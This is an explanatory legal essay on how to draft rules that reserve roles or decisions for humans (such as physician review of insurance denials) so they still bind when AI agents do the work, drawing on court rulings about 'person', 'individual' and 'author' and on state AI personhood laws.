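# Drafting human-only role requirements that still bind when AI agents do the work

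## What human-only rules are and how delegation to AI agents can empty them

A human-only role requirement is a rule that only a human may hold a role, perform an act or make a decision. Legislatures write such rules for doctors, teachers and company directors, courts write them for the lawyers who appear before them, and companies write them into their own policies. Many of these rules leave open how much of the work the human must do in person. This matters more now that software, and not just another human, can do most of the work, so that the person in the role may only have to press a button.

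Suppose a state requires a licensed physician to decide whether a health insurer may refuse to pay for a treatment. The insurer gives the job to an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. The agent collects the patient's records, compares them with the insurer's coverage criteria, concludes that the treatment is not medically necessary, writes the refusal letter with reasons and places the file in a queue. A physician on the insurer's staff sees a one-paragraph summary and clicks "approve". The file now bears a licensed physician's name. Whether the physician decided anything depends on what they did in the seconds before clicking, but the refusal may comply with the rule as worded either way.

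Washington State passed a similar law in 2026. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, describes it as requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. Requiring a physician to "review" a decision is weaker than requiring the physician to "decide". An insurer would argue, plausibly, that a physician who reads the agent's summary and clicks to approve has reviewed the decision.

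Delegation means handing a role's work or decisions to someone or something else. Professionals delegate routinely, and few human-only rules try to stop it altogether. A rule protects the reserved act, the particular thing that a human must do, which in the example is deciding on the refusal. A non-delegation clause forbids the role holder from delegating that act. A savings clause states what the rule does not forbid, such as using software to gather the records. A sign-off is a human's formal approval of work done by others or by a machine, and rubber-stamping is signing off without examining the matter. Statutes also use the term "automated decision systems" for software whose score, ranking or recommendation assists or replaces a human decision. An agent can include such a system and also do the surrounding clerical work.

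The act that a rule reserves for humans can be a small part of the job. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, split the tasks of some 900 occupations into smaller pieces to rate what AI can do with each. Their example is a tax preparer's return, which involves collecting and reviewing the client's papers, working out the taxable income, filling in the form, checking it, talking to the client and, as a separate step, authorising the return for submission. A rule that reserves only the authorisation for a human lets an AI agent do everything before it.

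### Kinds of human requirement

Human-only rules are common, and they do not all reserve the same thing. Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, sorts them into five kinds:

- Rules on who may act reserve an activity for licence holders. A federal district court in North Carolina upheld a state restriction on drone operators, whose maps and models counted as surveying without a licence.
- Rules on human involvement require staff to be there. Freight trains in the United States must carry a crew of two, where European countries have gone down to one.
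- Rules on who decides let software recommend and let only a human issue the decision that has legal effect. A doctor must make the final diagnosis even if an AI system summarised all the evidence.
- Rules on who controls the machine keep a human in a post that may involve little ordinary work. Commercial aircraft fly largely on automated systems and still need a pilot and a copilot.
- Rules on who bears responsibility attach a human to the outcome. Corporate officers certify regulatory filings, and a broker-dealer must supervise its trading algorithms.

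Rinehart estimates that around a fifth of all jobs require formal certification. In the past year, seven states passed laws that require human involvement in insurance coverage or reimbursement decisions.

AI agents threaten some of the five kinds of rule more than others. An inspector can still count the crew on a train, however much of the driving software does. Rinehart calls licensing the strongest form of exclusion, because a machine cannot qualify for a licence by itself. Licensing rules stop a machine from acting alone, but they are much less effective when a licensed human signs a machine's work, because they specify who may sign and often leave open how much the signer must have done. Rules on who decides look the most exposed, because the decision happens in somebody's head and the signature looks the same whether or not the signer thought about it.

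Statutory wording also varies widely. Khan finds bills that prohibit "solely relying" on AI, bills that make a human the "final" decision-maker, and others that require "oversight", "significant oversight", "review", "meaningful review", "involvement" or "intervention". A 2025 Virginia law requires "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions. A 2026 Illinois bill on nursing instead lists tasks that AI may not perform, including nursing assessments, care plans and decisions on triage or discharge. An agent's operator could satisfy the Virginia wording with very little human involvement. The Illinois list is harder to satisfy that way, but it doesn't specify what a nurse must do for the assessment to count as the nurse's own.

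### What the human is there to do

Some of this disorder arises because lawmakers never settled why they wanted a human. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers rarely specify the human's role, so nobody can judge whether adding the human worked. They list nine possible roles: correcting errors, taking over when the system breaks down, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, answering for the result, standing in as proof that somebody did something, slowing the process, keeping a job (the "warm body" role) and helping users deal with the machine. One person often fills several at once.

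The most familiar purpose of requiring a human is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud and begin taking their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. A later audit found that 93 percent of those accusations were wrong. Among accusations that a human had reviewed, 44 percent were still wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that review helped, though 44 percent is a poor result for a safeguard. Crootof and colleagues point out that a human who is there to correct errors must at least be able to change the outcome. The reviewer presumably also needs the underlying records, since a summary from the system under review will tend to repeat its mistakes.

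Answering for the result is a different job. Crootof and colleagues accept that a human can fairly be held responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without those, the human is what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a system they could not control. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched an error-prone new navigation system to manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards. The Navy charged him with homicide and later committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. A rule that requires only a signature invites the same arrangement for AI agents, in which someone is always answerable but could have prevented very little.

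In this account, giving reasons supports legitimacy because people accept a decision more readily, and can contest it, when someone explains it to them. The human needs insight into how the system reached its result, but not necessarily the power to change it. Crootof and colleagues cite a survey-based finding that the perceived legitimacy of a legal decision fell as AI involvement rose, though the source of the data mattered far more than who decided. They also warn that a human's involvement may make a decision look legitimate whether or not the explanation is accurate. Agents make this problem worse because they can write fluent reasons themselves. In the insurance example, the physician can sign the agent's explanation without ever having held the view it expresses.

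Dignity is harder to draft for. On the strong version of the argument, a decision is more respectful simply because a human made it, so almost any human decision-maker will do. On the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the human matters because of what they do, such as taking account of individual circumstances or letting the affected person object. A drafter who holds the weaker view has to require a hearing, because a human who never meets or hears from the patient gives the patient none of this.

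Job protection requires the least of the human, who only has to be present. Rhode Island's requirement of one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts, another of Rinehart's examples, is a good rule of this kind because anyone can count the tills. Crootof and colleagues complain that professionals often present job protection as error correction. This is less than candid, and it is also poor strategy, because if accuracy is the stated reason for keeping the human, a legislature can require more accurate software instead and the job will still be lost.

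The wording therefore has to follow the purpose:

| Purpose of the human | What the rule has to provide |
|---|---|
| Catching errors | Access to the underlying evidence, and authority to reject or change the result |
| Answering for the result | A named individual with the power, information and time to decide |
| Giving reasons and legitimacy | A duty to understand the grounds and to state them personally |
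| Dignity | A chance for the affected person to put their case to the human who decides |
| Protecting jobs | A minimum number or ratio of human staff |
| Slowing the process | Separate human approval of each case |

A rule that serves the role in one row of the table may do nothing for the role in another. For example, requiring two crew members on every train protects two jobs but may or may not prevent accidents. Crootof and colleagues recommend that rulemakers state the intended role or, failing that, require whoever designs or deploys the system to state it, and apply lighter scrutiny when the answer is well defended. The insurance rule is probably meant to stop wrongful refusals. If so, "A physician must review" is not enough, because it does not give the physician the records or the authority to reverse the agent's decision.

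### Three ways the rule fails

Even a drafter with a clear purpose can lose the human in three ways.

The wording of a rule may cover non-humans. In law, a natural person is a human being, while a legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties, including a company. If the statute lets a "person" decide on the refusal, a company may qualify, and it can use software to decide. Undefined job titles such as "reviewer" or "instructor" can leave a similar gap, which California's AB 2148 addresses with a definition.

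An organisation may also move the work to another organisation that the rule does not cover. A statute that binds "health insurers" may not bind a contractor that reviews claims for an insurer. The contractor's agent produces the refusals, the insurer passes them on, and each company can say that the other was responsible. Drafters usually address this with a look-through clause, which applies the rule to work done by contractors, affiliates or their software. Organisations can get a similar result with a nominee, a person who holds a role in name while someone or something else exercises it. For example, a contractor might appoint a medical director whose name goes on every file but who does not read the files.

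A human-only rule can also fail when the right human, in the right organisation, signs without deciding, as in the opening example. People were signing unread work long before AI, but a rule's wording can even reward it. Khan describes bills under which any human review of, say, a healthcare document removes the duty to disclose that AI produced it, and warns that "even a cursory review can become an escape clause". The human may also have no real choice. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a clerk at a motor vehicle department who can only tell complainants that the computer will not allow anything else. That clerk's presence would still satisfy a rule requiring a human at the counter.

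Each of the three failures needs its own fix. Writing "natural person" into the insurance rule doesn't stop a physician from clicking without reading, and strict conditions on the click don't help if the statute doesn't cover the contractor. Fixing only one of the three mostly shows those who want to avoid the rule which gaps remain.

### How much work is at stake

In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) estimate how much work carries a human requirement. They had two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, review all 18,796 task statements in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. For each task, the models rated how much a publicly available AI agent could do as of October 2026 and separately recorded whether an "accountability" barrier applied, meaning that law, licence or professional liability requires a human to perform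 the task or sign for it.

The published results give the share of each occupational group's work that the models flagged as having that barrier, with tasks weighted by importance and frequency. They do not include a total count of such tasks. The shares were 44.8 percent for professionals, 40.0 percent for technicians and associate professionals, 35.5 percent for managers and 10.8 percent for clerical staff. These are not legal findings, because the models had no access to statutes or the web, and the category mixes outright legal requirements with ordinary professional liability. They suggest that a human requirement affects roughly two fifths of professional and technical work.

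The models rated only 2.4 percent of tasks as ones an agent could complete from start to finish. They rated 47.6 percent as "partial delegation", where the agent does substantial parts of the work and a human still performs an essential step or checks and corrects the result. The physician with the queue is an example of partial delegation, which is the most common category by this estimate.

The boundary between the two levels is unclear, however. A group led by one of the authors rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers and judged 50 fully delegable. The models had rated 42 of those 50 partially delegable. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño attribute almost all of the difference to whether a human still needs to check work that the agent can finish. If informed people disagree about that, employers will too, and some will conclude that the check is a formality.

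How much work one signature may cover depends on how long an agent can run unaided. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses this as a time horizon. It records how long human experts need for each task in a test set, then finds the task length at which a model's estimated chance of success is 50 percent, or 80 percent for a stricter figure (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

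These are mostly tasks with checkable answers. In the same update, models did much worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more broadly that benchmark figures badly overstate how models perform on real work. For 1 September 2026, Naam derives a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about twelve minutes from its own internal use.

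Whoever drafts a human-only rule doesn't have to settle that dispute. If METR's figure carries over to ordinary work, a physician may approve a week of work that nobody watched with a single click. If Naam is right, agents will often get longer jobs wrong, and the physician reviewing their work will have more errors to find. In both cases, a rule that requires only a signature does little to protect the patient.

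## How courts have read "person", "individual" and "author"

A drafter must first choose a noun for the human in the rule. Lawmakers have used "person", "individual", "physician", "author", "inventor" and "driver", often without stating whether the word covers a company or a machine. Courts have now ruled on several of these words, and many of the recent rulings come from a campaign by Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who has asked patent and copyright offices in several countries to recognise his software as an inventor or an author. He has nearly always lost. The rulings help anyone who wants to keep a machine's name off a form, but they are much less useful for ensuring that the named human does the work.

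### "Person" includes companies

The Dictionary Act, the first section of the US Code, sets default definitions for federal statutes. Unless the context indicates otherwise, "person" and "whoever" include corporations, partnerships, associations and other organisations "as well as individuals".

The list includes companies but not software, so an AI agent doesn't count as a person under it. If Congress had written the insurance rule to require "a person" to decide on each refusal, the insurer itself would qualify by default and could leave the decision to its AI agent.

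Two more of the Act's default definitions are unhelpful here. "Officer" includes any person whom the law authorises to perform the duties of the office, so the word requires a human only if "person" does. "Signature" includes any mark that its maker intended as a signature. A click probably qualifies, and the definition doesn't require the maker to have read anything. The Act covers only federal statutes. States have similar provisions, but a company writing an internal policy has no default definitions and must supply its own.

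In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court split five to four over how much context it takes to limit "person" to human beings. A council of prison inmates, set up at the warden's request to pass on complaints, sued when officials stopped giving free tobacco to inmates who had no money. It asked to proceed without paying court fees, which the fee statute allowed for "a person who makes affidavit that he is unable to pay". The council's chairman swore that the warden did not let it hold any funds. An appeals court allowed the request because an association is a person under the Dictionary Act.

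Justice Souter, writing for the majority, reversed. "Context" meant the words of the statute and of related statutes, but "indicates" set a fairly low bar. The broad meaning of "person" did not have to produce an absurd result, only a bad enough fit. The majority found four signs of one:

- The statute let a court "request" a lawyer for a person who could not afford one, which suggests that Congress expected many applicants to go without. A human may appear in federal court without a lawyer, and an association may not.
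- It called the required affidavit an "allegation of poverty". The majority regarded poverty as a human condition, which an earlier case had measured by whether someone could still pay for the necessities of life.
- The applicant had to swear an oath, which an organisation cannot do. An officer could swear on its behalf, but a court might struggle to tell whether the officer of a loose association had any authority, and nobody can imprison an association for perjury.
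- The statute contained no test for when an organisation is unable to pay, or for when a court should look past it to its members' money.

Justice Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, thought that this reversed the default. An applicant had to be able to sue, make an affidavit and be short of money. An association can meet all three requirements, since an organisation does everything through agents. Justice Holmes had written of a company as "no poorer" after a transaction. The worries about perjury and members' money were policy questions, which Congress had presumably considered when it wrote "person". Justice Kennedy added that it was fair to ask whether the broad reading was workable, but that the majority had not shown it to be unworkable.

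Neither side is obviously wrong, which should worry a drafter. The fee statute required an oath and used the words "poverty" and "he", yet the Court came within one vote of applying it to an association. In 1993 an organisation's agent was a human being, so even under the dissent's broad reading a human would have signed the affidavit. That reading would not ensure human involvement if an insurer's agent is software.

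"Person" is safer in some contexts than in others. Thomas listed statutes on marriage, jury service and drunk driving as ones where it can only mean a human, and "a person licensed to practise medicine" probably belongs with them. "A person qualified to review claims" probably doesn't, because companies review claims as a business. The majority's point about the oath also suggests requiring the decision-maker to swear to something, with prison as a possible penalty for lying. That would give a court a reason to read the role as a human one, whichever noun the drafter uses.

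### "Individual" means a human being

Courts presume that "individual", unlike "person", excludes organisations. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the relatives of Azzam Rahim, an American citizen, alleged that Palestinian Authority intelligence officers arrested, tortured and killed him while he was visiting the West Bank in 1995. They sued the Authority and the Palestine Liberation Organization under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows suits against "an individual" who commits torture under the authority of a foreign nation. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an organisation is not an individual under the Act, so the suit failed.

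Justice Sotomayor started from ordinary speech, in which "the individual left the room" refers to a human being and nobody calls an organisation an individual. Congress usually follows the same usage. The Dictionary Act lists organisations and then adds "as well as individuals", treating the two as different. The wording of the torture statute also supported this reading. The sentence that creates liability uses "individual" five times, and four of those refer to the victim, who can only be human. Congress used the wider term "person" in the same sentence for those who may claim over a wrongful death.

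Congress can give "individual" a broader meaning, but a court needs some indication that it did so. An express definition would be enough, and the relatives found one in the tax code. It would also be enough if the narrower meaning led to a result so absurd that Congress could not have intended it. In practice, this puts the burden on whoever argues that the word covers a company, whereas *Rowland* put it on whoever argued that "person" did not.

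The family argued that reading "individual" narrowly could leave victims without an effective remedy, but the Court answered that this could not overcome the plain text. A human-only rule therefore needs two nouns. It should assign the role to an "individual" or a "natural person", but place the duty to comply and the liability for a breach on a "person", so that it binds the insurer as well as its physician. Using "individual" throughout would exempt the insurer.

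The Court also accepted that the torture statute reaches officers who do not carry out the torture themselves. An officer who gives the order is still an individual. That is plainly right for a statute about torture, but it shows that the word "individual" can require a human without specifying what that human must do in person.

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit used the same reasoning to rule out a machine as an inventor. Thaler had built an AI system called DABUS and in 2019 applied for US patents on two of its products, a "Neural Flame" and a "Fractal Container". He named DABUS as the sole inventor and said he had contributed nothing to their conception. In place of the inventor's surname, he wrote that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. He submitted the inventor's sworn statement on DABUS's behalf and filed a document assigning DABUS's rights to himself.

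Since 2011 the Patent Act has defined an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter. Judge Stark relied on *Mohamad* and found no ambiguity. The Act refers to the inventor as "himself or herself" and never as "itself". The inventor must also swear that they believe they are the original inventor, and nothing in the record showed that DABUS could form a belief. Thaler pointed out that another section allows "whoever invents" something to obtain a patent. The court agreed that "whoever" is broad, but the definition of "inventor" does not use it. Earlier decisions had refused to accept companies and governments as inventors.

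The opinion is short because one well-chosen noun in the statute largely decided the case. It is also narrow. The court noted that it was not deciding whether people can patent inventions they make with AI assistance, and nearly every applicant who uses AI is in that position.

### Titles that nobody defined

The Copyright Act gave judges less to go on, because it has no definition of "author". In the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Thaler had tried to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", with his "Creativity Machine" as the author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and the court upheld the refusal. Judge Millett inferred a human author from the rest of the statute:

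- Copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, which assumes an author who can own property.
- It generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.
- After an author's death, certain rights pass to a widow or widower, children or grandchildren.
- A transfer of copyright needs the owner's signature.
- Unpublished works have protection whatever the author's nationality or domicile.
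- Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions into one work.
- Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools, with owners who maintain and repair them.

None of these was decisive alone. Authors can be childless, and married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books although the law forbade them to own the copyright. But the court considered them together and reasoned that too much of the Act stops making sense if "machine" replaces "author". It added that the Copyright Office had formally required human authorship since 1973, and inferred that Congress adopted that settled meaning when it passed the Act in 1976. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, which leaves it in force without endorsing its reasoning.

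Thaler's best textual argument was that companies can already be authors, since an employer counts as the author of what its employees create. The court replied that the Act only allows an employer to be "considered the author". A human creates the work, and the law then transfers the authorship to the employer. Drafters of human-only rules should look out for phrases like this. Copyright law can safely use one because a human must first have made the work. If an insurance code provided, without a similar condition, that a reviewer's determination "is considered" the insurer's own, a company might hold a role that the legislature meant for a physician.

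A drafter cannot count on another court to infer from context that a term covers only humans. The Copyright Act is a long statute, and its references to widows and grandchildren suggest that an author is a human being. A human-only rule may be two sentences long, leaving a court almost no surrounding text from which to decide who can be a "reviewer".

The UK Patents Act 1977 defines an inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention". In the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Lord Kitchin held that an inventor must be a natural person. In ordinary English, a deviser is a person who devises something. Applicants must also identify "the person or persons" they believe to be the inventor, and everyone on the Act's closed list of those who may receive a patent is either the inventor or claims through the inventor. An earlier House of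 Lords decision had described the inventor as the natural person who came up with the inventive concept.

Kitchin thought that the provisions permitted only one interpretation. That seems right for excluding a machine but a little strong for excluding a company, because the definition of "inventor" does not contain the word "person", and the same section allows "any person", including a company, to apply for a patent. The requirement that an inventor be a natural person comes from the word "deviser" and from the earlier case. Using "individual" in the definition would have made that argument unnecessary.

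In 2021 Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia read a similar gap in a patent statute the other way. The statute did not define "inventor", and Beach held that DABUS could be one. Beach reasoned that "inventor" is an agent noun, like "computer" or "dishwasher", and that the agent can be a person or a machine. Beach also found that nothing in the statute excluded machines and that allowing them as inventors would serve its aim of promoting innovation. Five judges of the same court reversed the ruling in April 2022, holding that the right to a patent must begin with a human inventor, and the High Court of Australia later refused leave to appeal.

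That settles the matter for Australian patents. It doesn't dispose of the grammatical point, which applies equally well to "reviewer", "instructor", "operator" and "adviser".

An American regulator had already reasoned in much the same way about "driver". Google had designed a self-driving car with no steering wheel or pedals and asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration how the federal safety standards applied. The regulations defined the driver as the occupant seated immediately behind the steering control, and Google's car had no such occupant. In a letter of February 2016, the agency replied that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver, reasoning that if no occupant could drive the car, it was more reasonable to identify the driver as whatever was doing the driving.

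The letter interpreted technical standards for one vehicle design and had nothing to do with driving licences, but it shows how a job title can pass from a human to a machine even when the definition describes someone sitting in a seat. The standards dealt with such things as the position of controls and displays. Nobody had written them to keep a human at the wheel, so the agency had no such purpose to weigh against the practical reading. However, the braking standard required a foot control, and the agency would not interpret that requirement away, so Google would need an exemption or a change in the rule. The foot control requirement was harder to get around than the title, although nobody had included it to keep a human driving.

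Courts have been stricter when someone wanted a non-human to have rights. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer sued over the US Navy's sonar in the name of the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found nothing in the Constitution to stop Congress from letting animals sue. But the environmental statutes authorised suits by a "person", and their definitions of that word did not mention animals. The court held that if lawmakers wanted to take such an extraordinary step, they should say so plainly.

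*Naruto v. Slater* (2018) followed the same rule. A crested macaque in Indonesia had photographed itself with a photographer's unattended camera, and the campaign group PETA sued for copyright infringement on its behalf. The Ninth Circuit held that the Copyright Act does not expressly authorise animals to sue, and it also relied on the Act's references to children and widows. The Ninth Circuit has also held, partly relying on *Mohamad*, that "individual" excludes animals, as the Federal Circuit noted in Thaler's patent case.

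Under the reasoning in the animal cases, a statute that doesn't mention AI probably excludes it from "person", and some states have begun to exclude it expressly. Excluding AI from the definition is only a partial safeguard. The whales' lawyer, PETA and Thaler all sought official recognition for a non-human, but an insurer that uses an AI agent to refuse claims doesn't want that recognition and will readily put a physician's name on every file.

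### What the named human has to have done

Thaler's cases depended on his own insistence that he had not invented anything, which the courts accepted. Lord Kitchin observed that if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool, the outcome "might well have been different".

At the hearing, Kitchin had asked the patent office's barrister what would have happened if Thaler had named himself as the inventor. The High Court of England and Wales' *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025) reproduces the barrister's answer that the office would not have objected. The office does not ask whether the named person or a colleague made the invention. It has no power to find out whether the person exists, and the barrister said it does not check the electoral roll.

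Two days after the Supreme Court's judgment, Thaler filed a form naming himself as the inventor on a related application. In an accompanying statement, he said that DABUS had conceived the invention independently and that he was not an inventor under the traditional criteria. The office rejected the form. On appeal, the judge, Michael Tappin, accepted that the office may reject a statement of inventorship that is "obviously defective". He found that Thaler had identified DABUS as the actual deviser in his own papers. Tappin relied only on what Thaler had written in that filing, and declined to discuss how much a human must contribute to an AI-generated invention. Someone who filed the same form without the accompanying statement would apparently have had no difficulty.

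Germany's Federal Court of Justice had drawn a similar distinction in June 2024, according to the High Court of England and Wales. The German court accepted a designation of Thaler as inventor with a note that he had prompted, or caused, DABUS to generate the invention. It rejected a version with a note that DABUS had created the invention, because that called Thaler's designation into question. Both notes described the same events with different verbs.

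In June 2025 a Swiss court went further, holding that Thaler was an inventor because he had influenced DABUS through data and training and had recognised its output as an invention. If a drafter applied that standard to the insurance rule, a medical director who helped configure the claims agent and could tell a sound refusal letter from a bad one might count as having made every decision in the queue.

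Patent offices can accept the inventor's name they are given because somebody else is likely to check it. The UK Supreme Court explains that in Britain anyone who believes an applicant has named the wrong inventor can apply for a correction, and rival claimants can contest the right to a patent before or after it is granted. Those rivals have money at stake and often know who did what. A patient who receives a refusal letter also has a lot at stake, but can't see what happened inside the insurer. A human-only rule that accepts a name at face value, as a patent office does, needs some other way to check whether that person did the work.

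A remark in the American ruling on authorship is more troublesome than any of this. Thaler had complained that a human-authorship rule would deny protection to works made with AI. The D.C. Circuit answered that such works can still be protected as long as the author is a human, who may be whoever made, ran or used the AI. Those may be three different people, and the remark does not require any of them to have done a particular amount of work. If "reviewer" were read the same way, the physician who clicks "approve" would satisfy the insurance rule, and arguably so would the engineer who built the agent. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the case, predicts that the human-authorship requirement will have little practical effect because it amounts to treating whoever made or used the AI as the author in name.

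That looks too pessimistic for copyright itself. The court did not need to decide what makes a user an author, because Thaler had not raised his own authorship with the Copyright Office in time. It called disputes over how much the AI had contributed "neither here nor there" in a case where the application listed only a machine as the author.

The Copyright Office does take up those disputes. In 2023 it refused to register the AI-generated images in a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, although the application named a human author. In a January 2025 report, the office concluded that, with the tools then generally available, writing prompts alone does not give a person enough control over the output to count as its author. Creative selection, arrangement or modification of the output can earn protection, and the office decides case by case. Unlike most human-only rules, copyright law therefore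 has a second test, of how much the human contributed, which somebody who only pressed a button would fail.

The US patent office's November 2025 guidance on inventorship is closer to what a drafter needs. It replaced guidance from February 2024 that based inventorship on whether a human "significantly contributed" to an AI-assisted invention. The new guidance treats AI systems as instruments, comparable to laboratory equipment or a research database, and applies the same test, conception, to all inventions, whether or not the inventor used AI. Courts define conception as forming in one's mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete and working invention, so a general goal or a research plan is not enough. Owning or switching on the AI system doesn't amount to conception either.

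In the insurance example, the equivalent would be a duty on the physician to form their own definite view that the treatment is not medically necessary. A physician who clicks without reading has formed no view, so the test excludes the crudest rubber-stamping. It is less clear whether a physician who reads the agent's summary and finds it convincing would pass, because they hold a definite view but got it from the machine. When one person takes an invention from another, patent law can treat the person it was taken from as the true inventor. If the source is only an instrument, there is no other person to name, and whoever read the output is the obvious candidate. The patent office also generally presumes that the people named in an application are its inventors, so in most cases nobody will test the point unless the patent ends up in court.

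Treating AI as an instrument also makes its operator responsible for its output, as *In re Reynoso* (2007) illustrates. A man had paid to use a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. Customers typed in their information, and the software worked out which exemptions to claim and supplied the legal citations. The site's owner was not a lawyer. The Ninth Circuit held that the business behind the site had prepared the bankruptcy petition and had practised law without a licence. It treated the software's output as the operator's own conduct, even though a program had done the work.

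Treating software's output as the professional act of whoever operates it is the right result for a rule against unlicensed practice, but much less welcome in a rule that reserves a decision for a licensed human. A physician who operates the claims agent can then maintain that its several thousand refusals are the physician's own medical decisions. The court in *Reynoso* had no reason to consider this, since the operator in that case had no licence. Courts have sometimes insisted on a personal decision under differently worded statutes, but none of the rulings on "person", "individual" or "author" has done so. The insurance rule would have to provide expressly that an agent's output does not count as the physician's decision merely because the physician runs the agent.

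## Writing a definition that keeps AI systems out

Since 2022, several American legislatures have tried to specify in advance whether AI counts as a person, which courts had to infer from context. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee deny personhood to AI in general. California has instead defined one group of public school jobs as human, and has separately excluded AI from the word "person" in seven named statutes. A drafter can borrow useful wording from all of these laws, but they also contain mistakes that are easy to copy.

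### General bans on AI personhood

Legislators in twelve states have introduced bills of this kind since 2022, and four states have enacted them, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Ohio's House Bill 469, which has not passed, is the most relevant to human-only roles.

| State | What the text does to AI | How it treats companies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Forbids granting it "personhood", a word the law doesn't define | Preserves the status of entities recognised before 1 July 2022 | In force since July 2022 |
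| North Dakota | Excludes it from the general definition of "person" | Includes organisations in "person" | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids government bodies to grant it legal personhood or recognise it as having any | Leaves them off the list of excluded things | In force since May 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from "person" | Included them in "person" in the bill as filed | Enacted in April 2026 |
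| Ohio (HB 469) | Denies it personhood, declares it nonsentient and bars it from company posts | Includes any entity with legal personhood in "person" | Three committee hearings in late 2025, none listed since |

Concern about AI played little part in the earliest bans on AI personhood. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces Idaho's ban to Tammy Nichols, a state representative who was worried about legal rights for trees and farm animals. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects". Human beings are animals, and a company is arguably an inanimate object, so read literally, the draft denied personhood to nearly every legal person in the state. Nichols soon replaced it. The version that passed refers to "nonhuman animals" and has a savings clause for companies and other entities that Idaho recognised before 1 July 2022. Presumably the clause protects kinds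 of entity, so that it also covers a company formed in 2023, but leaving out the date would have avoided the question.

North Dakota's first draft would have denied personhood to corporations and governments as well. Legislators replaced it with a definition. Under the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, "person" means an individual, an organisation or a government body, and does not include "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object". This repeats Idaho's original mistake of writing "animal" instead of "nonhuman animal". A court is unlikely to conclude that humans are not persons, because the definition starts with "an individual", but the two halves of the sentence contradict each other.

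None of the four enacted laws requires a human to do anything. If a Tennessee statute reserved a decision for "a person", the 2026 law would exclude an AI agent but not a company, which also counts as a person under the Dictionary Act. AI Frontiers expects these laws to have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no legal rights to lose, and notes that the laws leave open whether software can run a corporation.

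In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the bill's sponsors cited companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives, and candidates who tried to run chatbots for office. Their bill would have excluded AI from the definitions of "person", "natural person" and "life", but the enacted version changes only "person", according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. Dropping "natural person" probably makes no difference, since the term already means a human being. If company law requires an officer to be a "person", the new definition prevents a robot from being chief executive, but a human can still take the title and leave the work to the software.

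Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) differs in binding only governmental entities, meaning courts, the legislature, local councils and any state or local body that makes rules or decides cases. It defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual, or of a person other than an individual. A medical licensing board is probably a governmental entity, and a licence to practise is plausibly one of those rights, so the law gives Utah a decent argument against ever licensing a machine. The law doesn't restrict how a private insurer uses software. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged the law in January 2025. Liebman reports that a trial court dismissed the case that May without ruling on the merits.

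The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* comes closer to a human-only rule. Under the bill, an AI system may not be "designated, appointed, or serve as" an officer, director, manager or similar role in any legal entity, and any purported appointment is void. "Serve as" is the most useful phrase because it might cover software that does a director's job without a formal appointment. But the bill doesn't define the phrase, and the voiding provision mentions only appointments. A company that appoints a human director and has an AI agent make the decisions has made no improper appointment. The clause also excludes AI without requiring a human, so where the law lets one company manage another, an AI-run company could still be the manager.

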